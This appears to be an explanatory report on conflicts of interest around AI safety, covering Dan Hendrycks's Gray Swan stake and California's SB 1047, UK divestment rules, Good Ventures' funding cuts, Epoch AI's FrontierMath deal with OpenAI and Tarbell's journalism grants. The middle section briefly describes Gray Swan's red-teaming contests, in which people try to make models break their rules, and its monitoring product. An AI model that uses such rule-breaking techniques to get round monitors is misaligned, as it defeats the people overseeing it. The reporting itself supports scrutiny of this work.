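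The auditing rules changed twice that summer, as shown by the committee's analysis, the July text and the final version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Version | Audits begin | Who could act as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2028 | A firm accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July 2024 | 2028 | A third party that follows best practice |
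| Final | 2026 | A third party that follows best practice and state regulations on independence, due by 2027 |

The June version probably explains why the original Pirate Wires article said, mistakenly, that the state body could designate auditors, an error the site corrected. The final version brought the first audits forward by two years, which would have strengthened the charge, but by then Hendrycks had promised to give up his shares.

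The final bill also would have barred members of the board overseeing the new system from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. That would have ruled out shares in OpenAI or Google, but probably not shares in a company that only sold them testing tools.

### What Hendrycks gave up and what he kept

Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July. The company took no position on SB 1047, but said that it was not and would not be "an AI compliance auditing company" and that its products would not be designed to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. This addressed the charge about audits but not the one about testing, because a law can increase sales of a product that was not designed for it. The company could also drop the promise later.

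According to the same statement, Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and to stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. He would therefore make nothing if Gray Swan went into auditing after all. The statement did not include the recipient, date or price of the shares. Selling at a price that already reflected hopes for the bill would have let him keep part of the gain.

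Hendrycks kept his tie to Gray Swan after giving up his stake. He had helped start the company, so he could still want it to succeed, and he could still advise it on what to build. Giving up the stake also did not address Open Philanthropy's grants to his center, which Pirate Wires put at around $10 million.

Gray Swan has since become a supplier to the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced in May 2026 that the company had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers. The announcement names Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter as the company's founders and does not mention Hendrycks. Besides Shade, Gray Swan sells Cygnal, which monitors AI systems in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. It also runs contests in which people try to make models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan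 relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI were sponsoring $300,000 in prizes for one of them. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

None of this is compliance auditing, so the company seems to have kept its word. But in the 2026 announcement, the company warned potential customers that tightening regulation was raising the cost of running unsecured AI, so regulation is part of its sales pitch, much as Pirate Wires had expected.

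California passed a successor law, SB 53, in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but only after legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded. Illinois, however, now has a legal market for audits because its new law requires large AI developers to undergo audits by independent third parties, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Had Hendrycks kept his stake, critics could have raised the same objection every time he spoke about such a law.

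Gray Swan now has a problem unrelated to Hendrycks's shares. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for 78 model releases, including models from companies whose payments Gray Swan depends on.

### What it cost and what it achieved

The figure most often given for the stake, about $20 million, is wrong. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to use it to discredit his lobbying. After readers questioned this, Alexander added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount" and that the $20 million was equity Hendrycks says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

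The correction matters because Hendrycks had no xAI equity to give away and was already working there without any in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. Refusing xAI equity may well have been the larger sacrifice, but it was not a response to the critics of 2024. Nobody has published a value for his Gray Swan shares. The company had only just launched, so he mostly gave up the chance that the shares would one day be worth a lot. Investors put in $40 million two years later, which suggests that this chance was real.

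Giving up the shares stopped critics from saying that Hendrycks still had a financial stake, but coverage of the episode continued. Goldman retold it in November 2024, when Hendrycks took another job, and reported the divestment alongside the accusation. Pirate Wires added two corrections to its article, but neither mentioned that he had given up the shares. Other opponents criticized his funders instead. In August the newsletter From the New World called his center "Doomer-backed" and wrote that the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors", a complaint that giving up the shares could not address. Alexander, who already supported Hendrycks, wrote that he had a reputation for being incorruptible.

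There is little sign that giving up the stake affected the bill. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom said he did so because a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Alexander didn't believe him and blamed lobbying by wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway. Hendrycks's shares played no part in either explanation. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill, and they would have had the same reasons to oppose it if he had never owned any shares.

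Critics did not apply the same standard to both sides. An article that Alexander quoted complained about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose attack on the bill in *Fortune* influenced members of Congress. Neither the magazine nor the congressional statements mentioned that she had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom named her an adviser on AI governance. The bill failed even though Hendrycks had given up his stake, and Li kept hers. This suggests that divesting brings little political benefit when opponents face no pressure to do the same, though it doesn't excuse his conflict.

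### Working for a dollar

When Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, he told TIME that he held no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) describes the same terms. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares data that companies use to train AI models. He told Goldman that he had no equity in Scale AI and earned $12 a year there.

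Refusing the money at the outset has advantages over giving it up later. There are no shares to value, the adviser never quietly holds any, and critics can't claim they forced the decision. It is odd that Hendrycks did not follow his own rule at Gray Swan, whose business was more closely related to the bill than almost any other company's.

A token salary doesn't remove other interests, though, since an adviser to Musk gets plenty of recognition and advancement. SB 1047 would also have regulated xAI. The company and Musk both supported the bill, and Alexander imagined that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit. An opponent could instead suspect that an xAI adviser was helping to write rules for its competitors. The evidence for that is thin, since xAI would have had the same duties. Joining the company doesn't seem to have softened Hendrycks's views either. His center's newsletter had warned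 that a new Musk venture would intensify the race between AI developers, and after taking the job he told TIME that the warning still stood.

### Ian Hogarth and the British rules

A year before the Gray Swan dispute, the British government dealt with a similar conflict in advance. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on AI safety research and later became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth owned shares in several AI companies. The press release announcing his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, stated that he had agreed to divest personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) or "foundation model safety tools", a category that would have included Gray Swan.

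According to the UK government's official register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, officials decided that four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He divested the first three, along with a holding in Faculty that was outside the scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but made arrangements not to profit from them personally. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information.

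Hogarth made this agreement with the department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, and the government promised "regular checks and controls" as the taskforce's work changed. The agreement also set the sale price, which Gray Swan's statement did not address. The buyers paid what the shares were worth when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. For another appointee, the UK government reserved the right to decide whether he could keep any gain above the value on the day before his term began.

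Hogarth may have missed out on a fortune by selling at June 2023 prices, given Anthropic's record flotation three years later. The register does not list the size of his holding, so the amount is unknown.

The arrangement still let him remain a partner at Plural, the venture capital fund he had founded, though he agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope. He could also keep an indirect interest in such companies as a passive minority investor in a collective fund. But these exceptions were listed on a public register, so anyone could see them and object.

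Hendrycks may have given up as much of his stake as Hogarth did, but outsiders had to take more on trust. Hendrycks acted after an accusation, on terms that he and his company chose, and no official confirmed that he had followed through. Hogarth got a powerful post in return for selling, and because the job required it, selling didn't reflect on his honesty. Hendrycks held no public office, and no California official was responsible for telling a bill's private advocates which shares to sell.

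People in public office do not always deal with a conflict of interest before critics notice it. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, the chair of Britain's research funding agency Aria, took a job running international affairs at Anthropic and at first planned to keep both roles. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest". A week later Clifford announced that he would step down as chair, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The government asked him to stay, under safeguards, until 6 November while it looked for a replacement, and he agreed.

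## Good Ventures funds fewer causes

In June 2024, a month before Hendrycks gave up his shares, Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller areas within its existing programmes and, by default, not to take on new causes in the near term. Some people who lost funding as a result thought Moskovitz, a billionaire, was protecting his reputation. He gave a wider set of reasons, in which criticism of his conflicts of interest barely figured.

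### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The areas Good Ventures left made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one programme. It did not close any whole programme, and it expected its total giving to keep growing. It said that it had expanded fast and that supporting so many causes had "stretched us too thin". It had already told the affected grantees about the decision, and it wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

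Good Ventures itself decided to fund fewer causes, although it usually relied on Open Philanthropy's staff to choose them. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced the decision in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He apologised to grantees for the surprise and said that Good Ventures would not fund, for example, research on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. His staff had wanted to explore the subject.

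Neither organisation published a list of the areas, so forum readers put one together. It included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds. Groups connected to the "rationality" community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and was early to worry about AI, also lost support. Leaf, which runs programmes for high-school students, reported in a later forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* (2024), that Open Philanthropy no longer funded community-building aimed at minors. Leaf described this as Open Philanthropy's policy, so it may have been separate from Good Ventures' shift.

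The exits affected a small share of Good Ventures' giving. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put its giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, so the exits, at under five percent, would be worth less than $30 million. But some of the fields were so small that Good Ventures paid for much of the work in them. Open Philanthropy supplied 80 to 90 percent of the Shrimp Welfare Project's funding. According to Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024), Open Philanthropy also covered about half the budget of that group, which funds and promotes research on the lives of wild animals.

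In the cases grantees described, Good Ventures let existing grants run out instead of cancelling them, which gave these groups one to two years' notice. One forum commenter had worried about a faster exit and compared it to a mass layoff, where workers need extra time because everyone in their trade is looking for a job at once.

### Why Moskovitz wanted fewer causes

Moskovitz spent hours answering questions under Berger's post. His main explanation was that he was limited less by capital than by "energy, attention, stress, political influence", and that every cause used up some of these. He found this harder to accept when he lacked conviction about a cause. He had thought for a long time about whether to help insects as well as chickens, cows and pigs, and still wasn't persuaded. He wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over that work.

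He also felt responsible for what his money did. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants, and when he tried to remove only the troublesome ones, he could not identify them in advance. He said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He no longer wanted to learn that he had paid to give somebody he loathed a platform.

Reputation was also a factor, though how much is disputed. Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to avoid causes that might embarrass them or that seemed "weird" in ways that would hurt them. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, but said the harm fell on the whole movement. He wrote that research on digital minds could make people think fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films. He later withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it, and complained that people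 kept reducing everything he said to "PR risk".

He had a point, since his doubts about insects had little to do with publicity. But he also gave an example of reputational harm. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin, and a public statement explaining this had barely helped. Reputational harm was clearly one of the problems Moskovitz wanted to reduce, and he found it hard to separate from the others.

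In his comments, Moskovitz didn't mention his Anthropic shares or the Politico articles. The closest he came to addressing conflict-of-interest criticism was saying that he feared retribution for his national political work, which he continued because he believed in it. When a commenter pointed out that most of the past year's bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping, especially AI risk, Moskovitz agreed that the attention would continue and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

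The grants Good Ventures kept are stronger evidence that it was not trying to satisfy the critics quoted by Politico, since that would have meant ending its funding for AI fellows in Washington. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, confirmed after the November 2024 election that Good Ventures still funded Horizon's fellows (lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*). Good Ventures therefore kept the ties that had led to accusations of bias in AI policy, while the Shrimp Welfare Project, which nobody had accused of influencing AI law, had to look for a new donor.

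### Should a donor's reputation limit what a field studies?

Habryka was the most persistent critic of the decision, and he had a stake in it because his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, lost its Good Ventures funding. Lightcone runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024) that Good Ventures would reject almost any recommendation to fund "rationality community building", even when this was a small part of a group's work.

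Habryka argued that his group's loss of funding had little to do with how useful its work was. He said most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had surveyed people whose work it valued about what had helped them, then compared the cost of that help across organisations. LessWrong came second of the five that Habryka listed, at $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers service 80,000 Hours. The survey was old by 2024 and was only one of the things Open Philanthropy considered, but it suggests that poor results weren't the reason his group lost its funding.

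Habryka's broader objection was that nobody knows in advance which questions about AI will matter. If a field's main donor rules out whatever looks strange, researchers may never find out that a strange question was important. In a comment on Berger's post, he said the policy was more a "blacklist" of methods, associations and conclusions than a shorter list of priorities. Another commenter gave a practical reason to study digital minds. People might be able to pay AI systems to reveal goals their makers did not intend, but someone would first have to work out what such systems want, if anything.

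A commenter from animal welfare made a similar argument from the history of effective altruism. The commenter considered stunning shrimp before slaughter among the most cost-effective ways to help animals, and said it had found funding only because effective altruists were once willing to explore odd ideas. By contrast, other groups were already campaigning for chickens before the movement's money arrived.

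Moskovitz accepted part of the charge, conceding that he had needed "broad strokes" because he couldn't know every grantee. He preferred missing some good grants to remaining answerable for a community he no longer wanted to support. He told Habryka that rationalists who wanted freedom to act as they chose should find donors who shared their outlook, and suggested that they treat his departure as evidence of how their ideas struck people they might want to persuade. Habryka agreed that he should learn something from it.

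Others defended Moskovitz on principle. One commenter thought it healthy for people to fund only what they fully believed in, since the best of the abandoned projects would probably attract donors who believed in them more. Another, replying to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025), a post about a podcast interview with Habryka, argued that it was unfair to call the motive reputational. This commenter thought Moskovitz did not want to be morally responsible for views he found objectionable, whether or not anyone noticed. The commenter admitted knowing little about the background, but Moskovitz's own remark about paying for a platform fits this reading.

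These defences show that Moskovitz was entitled to stop funding some causes, which Habryka never really denied, but they don't address his point about the effect on research. When one donor pays for most of a field, that donor's reasonable personal choice can determine what everyone else can study.

The term "conflict of interest" applies better to Open Philanthropy's staff than to Moskovitz. He was spending his own money, and nobody had trusted him to ignore his own preferences, but his advisers were supposed to judge which grants would do the most good. Habryka expected their estimates to be worst on subjects where Good Ventures had strong views about reputation, because repeated disagreement with their main donor would damage the relationship. He gave no example of an estimate that had changed for this reason. Muehlhauser replied that even his AI staff disagreed among themselves about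 which grants to recommend, so Open Philanthropy had never had a single verdict for a donor to distort.

One proposal was for Good Ventures to endow an independent body with a large sum and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had suggested this himself, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. After the Boudin affair, he believed them. Habryka agreed that critics would still blame Moskovitz, but wanted the endowment anyway because it would create a second decision-maker.

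Moskovitz and Habryka both hoped for more donors, but another commenter saw a difficulty that neither had resolved. A dominant funder can refuse to support projects that would embarrass everyone, but when there are many funders, one of them will usually agree. The commenter blamed the rapid spending of Bankman-Fried's FTX money for several such projects. A field that wants many donors may therefore have to accept less control over its reputation.

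### Guessing at the rules

The missing list caused a separate argument. Small donors asked for it so they could fill the gaps, and one reader wondered how anyone would know to help invertebrates when Berger had mentioned only digital minds. Rufus Pollock complained that the official statement had almost no substance (Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*).

Moskovitz had chosen to say little. He wrote that "additional information is used as additional attack surface area", and that he would be "less legible instead". He later explained that he had meant attacks from effective altruists, who argued over every boundary he drew.

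One dispute over the narrower funding concerned conservative groups. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly to the right of centre. The leader of another organisation replied on the forum, "This is false", without giving evidence. Readers then searched old grants for counterexamples and found three to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, for work on immigration, and one in 2021 to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Habryka used an AI model to search the 2024 grants, and it found no right-leaning American groups. He acknowledged that the search was imperfect and covered less than a year of the new policy.

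Muehlhauser eventually wrote that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He did not say which kinds, and described the boundaries as fuzzy. But he thought Habryka had greatly exaggerated, since Good Ventures paid for plenty of work that involved talking to Republicans and his team regularly sent conservative projects to other donors. He wrote that millions of dollars were available, but too few projects were good enough to receive them. Habryka replied that the team didn't know many of the people who could run such projects.

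Most of this argument would have been unnecessary if Good Ventures had published even a rough rule. Another participant in that discussion was careful not to criticise donors for having preferences, but said a funder of this size should state them openly. Someone who learns the main donor will never support a subject might decide to earn money to fund it instead of spending years preparing for a job that won't exist.

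Vague rules can also make people censor themselves. In the podcast interview introduced in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand, 2025), Habryka claimed that a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation. He said a project that was safe but took some explaining would fail, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, a sensible applicant would avoid anything that needed explaining. Open Philanthropy declined to take part in a recording and sent a written response.

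There is some evidence that people held back, but it is thin. A new donor that rescued several animal charities reportedly didn't publish a list of them because at least one thought being named would harm its reputation. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report of "a chilling effect", said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it. Habryka thought a group could lose its grant for openly criticising Moskovitz, though he agreed that Open Philanthropy worked with people who were highly critical of it. His own case can't settle the matter, because he had already lost Good Ventures' funding by the time he was criticising it this loudly.

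Good Ventures' response was almost the opposite of disclosure. It made fewer grants that critics could object to and said less about how it chose the others. That may have spared Moskovitz some arguments, but it made it harder for outsiders to judge whether a grant or a refusal reflected the merits of the work.

He explained his doubts at length in forum comments, which few billionaires do, and several readers thanked him for his candor. But others paraphrased him in ways he thought were wrong, and at one point he called it a mistake to have spoken up. He has since deleted his account, so his comments, the fullest explanation of the decision, no longer carry his name.

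### Who paid for the dropped work

The animal charities quickly found a replacement funder. The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before and backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, every regular grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme had to drop.

| Grantee | Open Philanthropy grant ran until | Navigation Fund commitment |
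|---|---|---|
| New York University's wild animal programme | August 2025 | About $200,000 a year |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | End of 2025 | About one year of funding |
| Wild Animal Initiative | June 2026 | About $1 million for six months |

This kept the groups going but left them with less than they had expected. Wild Animal Initiative had hoped that Open Philanthropy would keep increasing its support and pay for new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception. Instead, it thought it might have to cut its grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80 percent. Rethink Priorities, a research group, secured money for its insect work through 2026 but not for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. The Arthropoda Foundation, set up to help scientists who study insect welfare, had not replaced all the lost money by late 2024.

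McCaleb's role partly supports both sides of the earlier argument. Habryka had said that unusual causes attracted donors like McCaleb, and Moskovitz had said that other donors would fund those causes.

Lightcone had a harder time, though Good Ventures was only partly to blame. Lightcone's two other main backers were FTX's charitable fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FTX's fund had collapsed, and because of the resulting legal settlement, Lightcone would for years receive only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded it. McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had each given Lightcone $1 million in 2023, before the announcement, but its spending still fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. In December 2025 it was asking the public for about $2 million to get through the next year, according to *Toss a bitcoin to your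 Lightcone* (habryka, 2025).

Digital minds research did best of all. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, offered fellowships and grants for it with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures (*Digital sentience funding opportunities*, 2025). The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* called this the first large-scale funding call for the subject. A second call, Longview's *Request for Proposals*, closed in July 2026. It offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year.

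On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some research on humanity's long-term prospects, case by case. He didn't explain why. Digital minds had become a more respectable subject in the meantime, and Anthropic had hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its models, so funding the subject probably carried less reputational risk. Berger played down the change because Open Philanthropy was by then directing more money from other donors.

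His update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Wild Animal Initiative, which set a budget target of $4.1 million for 2026, still cited Open Philanthropy's exit as a reason individual donors mattered so much. In late 2024, it had thought The Navigation Fund was more likely than not to support it through 2027, but less likely than not through 2028.

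## Disclosure rules at Epoch AI and the Tarbell Center

Moskovitz had concluded that explaining his grants only gave critics more to attack. Two organisations that his money supports, Epoch AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, could not easily follow his example. Epoch measures what AI systems can do and Tarbell pays reporters to cover AI, so their work is of little use to people who don't trust it. Epoch did not disclose a sponsor until the sponsor allowed it to, then tightened its disclosure rules after contributors complained. Tarbell routinely names its larger donors, but critics still attacked it.

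### The FrontierMath contract

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or set of test problems for comparing AI models. The problems were new and unpublished, which was meant to stop models from learning the answers in training. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and announced that it had scored 25.2 percent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark only after this announcement, in a new version of its paper.

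That acknowledgement left out what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test in-house as often as it liked, unlike its competitors.

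The 50 held-back problems were meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores, but Epoch was still "finalizing" them when it wrote the clarification. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said at the time that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score. He believed it was genuine but would not vouch for it. OpenAI, which had made the model and owned the test, was the only source for the score when it was attracting the most attention.

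OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and developing the ones that score best. Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems or used them to select models.

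More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Their nondisclosure agreements covered only the problems, and most of them assumed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the LessWrong post as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access.

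Besiroglu apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. In a fuller account, Epoch said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It had asked for permission before the November announcement, but chose to announce the benchmark without it. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so it doesn't explain why many of the mathematicians were told nothing about the funding. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have refused any deal that kept contributors uninformed.

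People angry about the contract disagreed about what was wrong with it. One commenter objected only to the concealment, not to OpenAI's money or access. Others objected to the access itself. They thought some mathematicians had joined because they believed the benchmark would warn the world about dangerous abilities, but had instead given OpenAI a target to aim for. Earlier disclosure would have helped those mathematicians most, because they could have declined the work. An apology could not restore that choice, since OpenAI already owned their problems by January.

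Epoch took OpenAI's money because good benchmark problems are expensive, and it had approached several other funders first. It has not published how much OpenAI paid. One reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

### What Epoch publishes now

In the clarification, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding before they start work, and to announce publicly who sponsors each benchmark and who can see its data. Naming only the sponsor isn't enough. Readers of the December acknowledgement could learn that OpenAI had helped, but not that it held the answers.

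Epoch AI also publishes a list of its donors and customers, *Our Funding*, which includes every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96 percent of the total from donations with a stated amount. Of that $47.8 million, $22.7 million came in October 2026. Politico asked Horizon for a similar figure in 2023 and got no answer, whereas readers can calculate Epoch's from its list.

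The list gives less detail about paid work. Epoch names the customer and the project but not the price, and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. OpenAI appears three times, for the original benchmark and for two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. Google DeepMind and xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot in 2024. These companies make the models that Epoch compares, so a sceptical reader would most want to know how much they paid. Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, which somewhat limits how much the missing figures could matter.

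Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge but also an institutional conflict of interest, because investors care about Epoch's published research on how fast AI is advancing. Epoch does not say which stocks it owns or how much they are worth. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* covered its contracts with AI companies under the heading "Conflict of Interest". The current version covers the investments in a list of frequently asked questions.

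### How Tarbell pays for journalism

Tarbell, which started in 2022, places fellows in newsrooms much as Horizon places them in government offices. Its fellows train full-time for three months and then report on AI for a newsroom for nine months, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Tarbell interviews applicants first, and then the newsrooms do. Tarbell pays most fellows between $75,000 and $120,000, and senior ones up to $135,000. Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News and The Verge have taken fellows. The yearly intake grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

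The Tarbell Center also pays for individual pieces of reporting. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, put these earlier grants at $1,000 to $20,000 each and about $400,000 in total over four years. The new fund, which Tani (2026) first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, typically gives $50,000 to $500,000 to newsrooms and large projects. The first two grants went to NPR, the American public broadcaster, which received $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk that covers AI alongside politics and money.

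According to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, Tarbell has received $26 million since 2022, with 89 percent from Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, less than 1 percent of the total.

That small gift caused the most awkward episode. In October, NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they saw as intimidation. A Tarbell fellow had written the story, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in it. That December, Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. NBC added a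 disclosure to the article without drawing attention to it.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known that one party to a dispute was helping to fund the organisation that paid the reporter, which was at least an apparent conflict. But OpenAI objected to the funding and did not point to an error in the story, and NBC's own editors had supervised the work. Tarbell lists the institute as a donor on its website, but hardly anyone looks up who funds a reporter's fellowship, so such ties have to be disclosed in the article itself for readers to take them into account.

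### Does the money slant the coverage?

Before Bass alleged that this money buys frightening journalism, the Washington Examiner had made a similar but more careful argument in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The newspaper reviewed the articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. It concluded that donors worried about AI were paying for stories that amplified their worries.

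The review doesn't establish that, because it did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also often write about what goes wrong with AI. Many of the stories it listed were about deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres. These topics are closer to the present-day harms that Raji accused Open Philanthropy's network of neglecting than to human extinction. The newspaper also acknowledged that some fellows had written favourable stories, and that bad news attracts more readers whoever pays for it. Tani found that fellows had criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

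The newspaper had a stronger argument about how much reporting the money makes possible. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom that cannot afford its existing staff will welcome a reporter it doesn't have to pay, and that reporter covers AI because the donors chose to fund AI coverage.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, answers that "firewalls" give donors no say over Tarbell's work and Tarbell no say over what newsrooms publish. Tarbell says it picks fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Creative Writing News also lists Newton on the panel that judges Tarbell's smaller reporting grants. A published rule should cover ties like this, although this one does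 not show favouritism in the NPR grant, which came from a different fund.

These firewalls, like RAND's guidelines, don't determine which subjects get funded, and Tarbell has stated preferences about that. Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* invited proposals on harms from advanced models, the inner workings of AI companies and their lobbying. Investigative reporters usually look for wrongdoing, so these are ordinary topics for accountability journalism. But with these preferences, a reporter with a good story about a useful medical AI would have a harder time getting a grant.

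Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, sets a lower threshold of $5,000 in its standards, which Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* adopts. The difference hardly matters for Tarbell because one donor supplies 89 percent of its money. Tarbell would find it much harder to meet another of the institute's standards, which requires newsrooms to refuse donors whose interests conflict with their work. Coefficient Giving funds many of the groups that an AI reporter has to write about.

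AI companies fund journalism too. In 2023, OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in technology credits. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported a further $5 million in July 2026. Tom Rubin, an OpenAI executive, said the company was committed to such deals because they show that the technology "can benefit society". OpenAI therefore also has a point of view about AI, but its money has mostly helped newsrooms use AI, while Tarbell's pays people to report on AI companies.

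### Transformer's rules

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an AI news site that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* is unusually specific about which ties its journalists may have and which they must disclose. It lists its last update as September 2025, a month before the NBC story, but it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted in November.

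| Tie | Rule | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| A funder, or someone who works for one, features in a story | Transformer may publish the story | The article discloses the funding |
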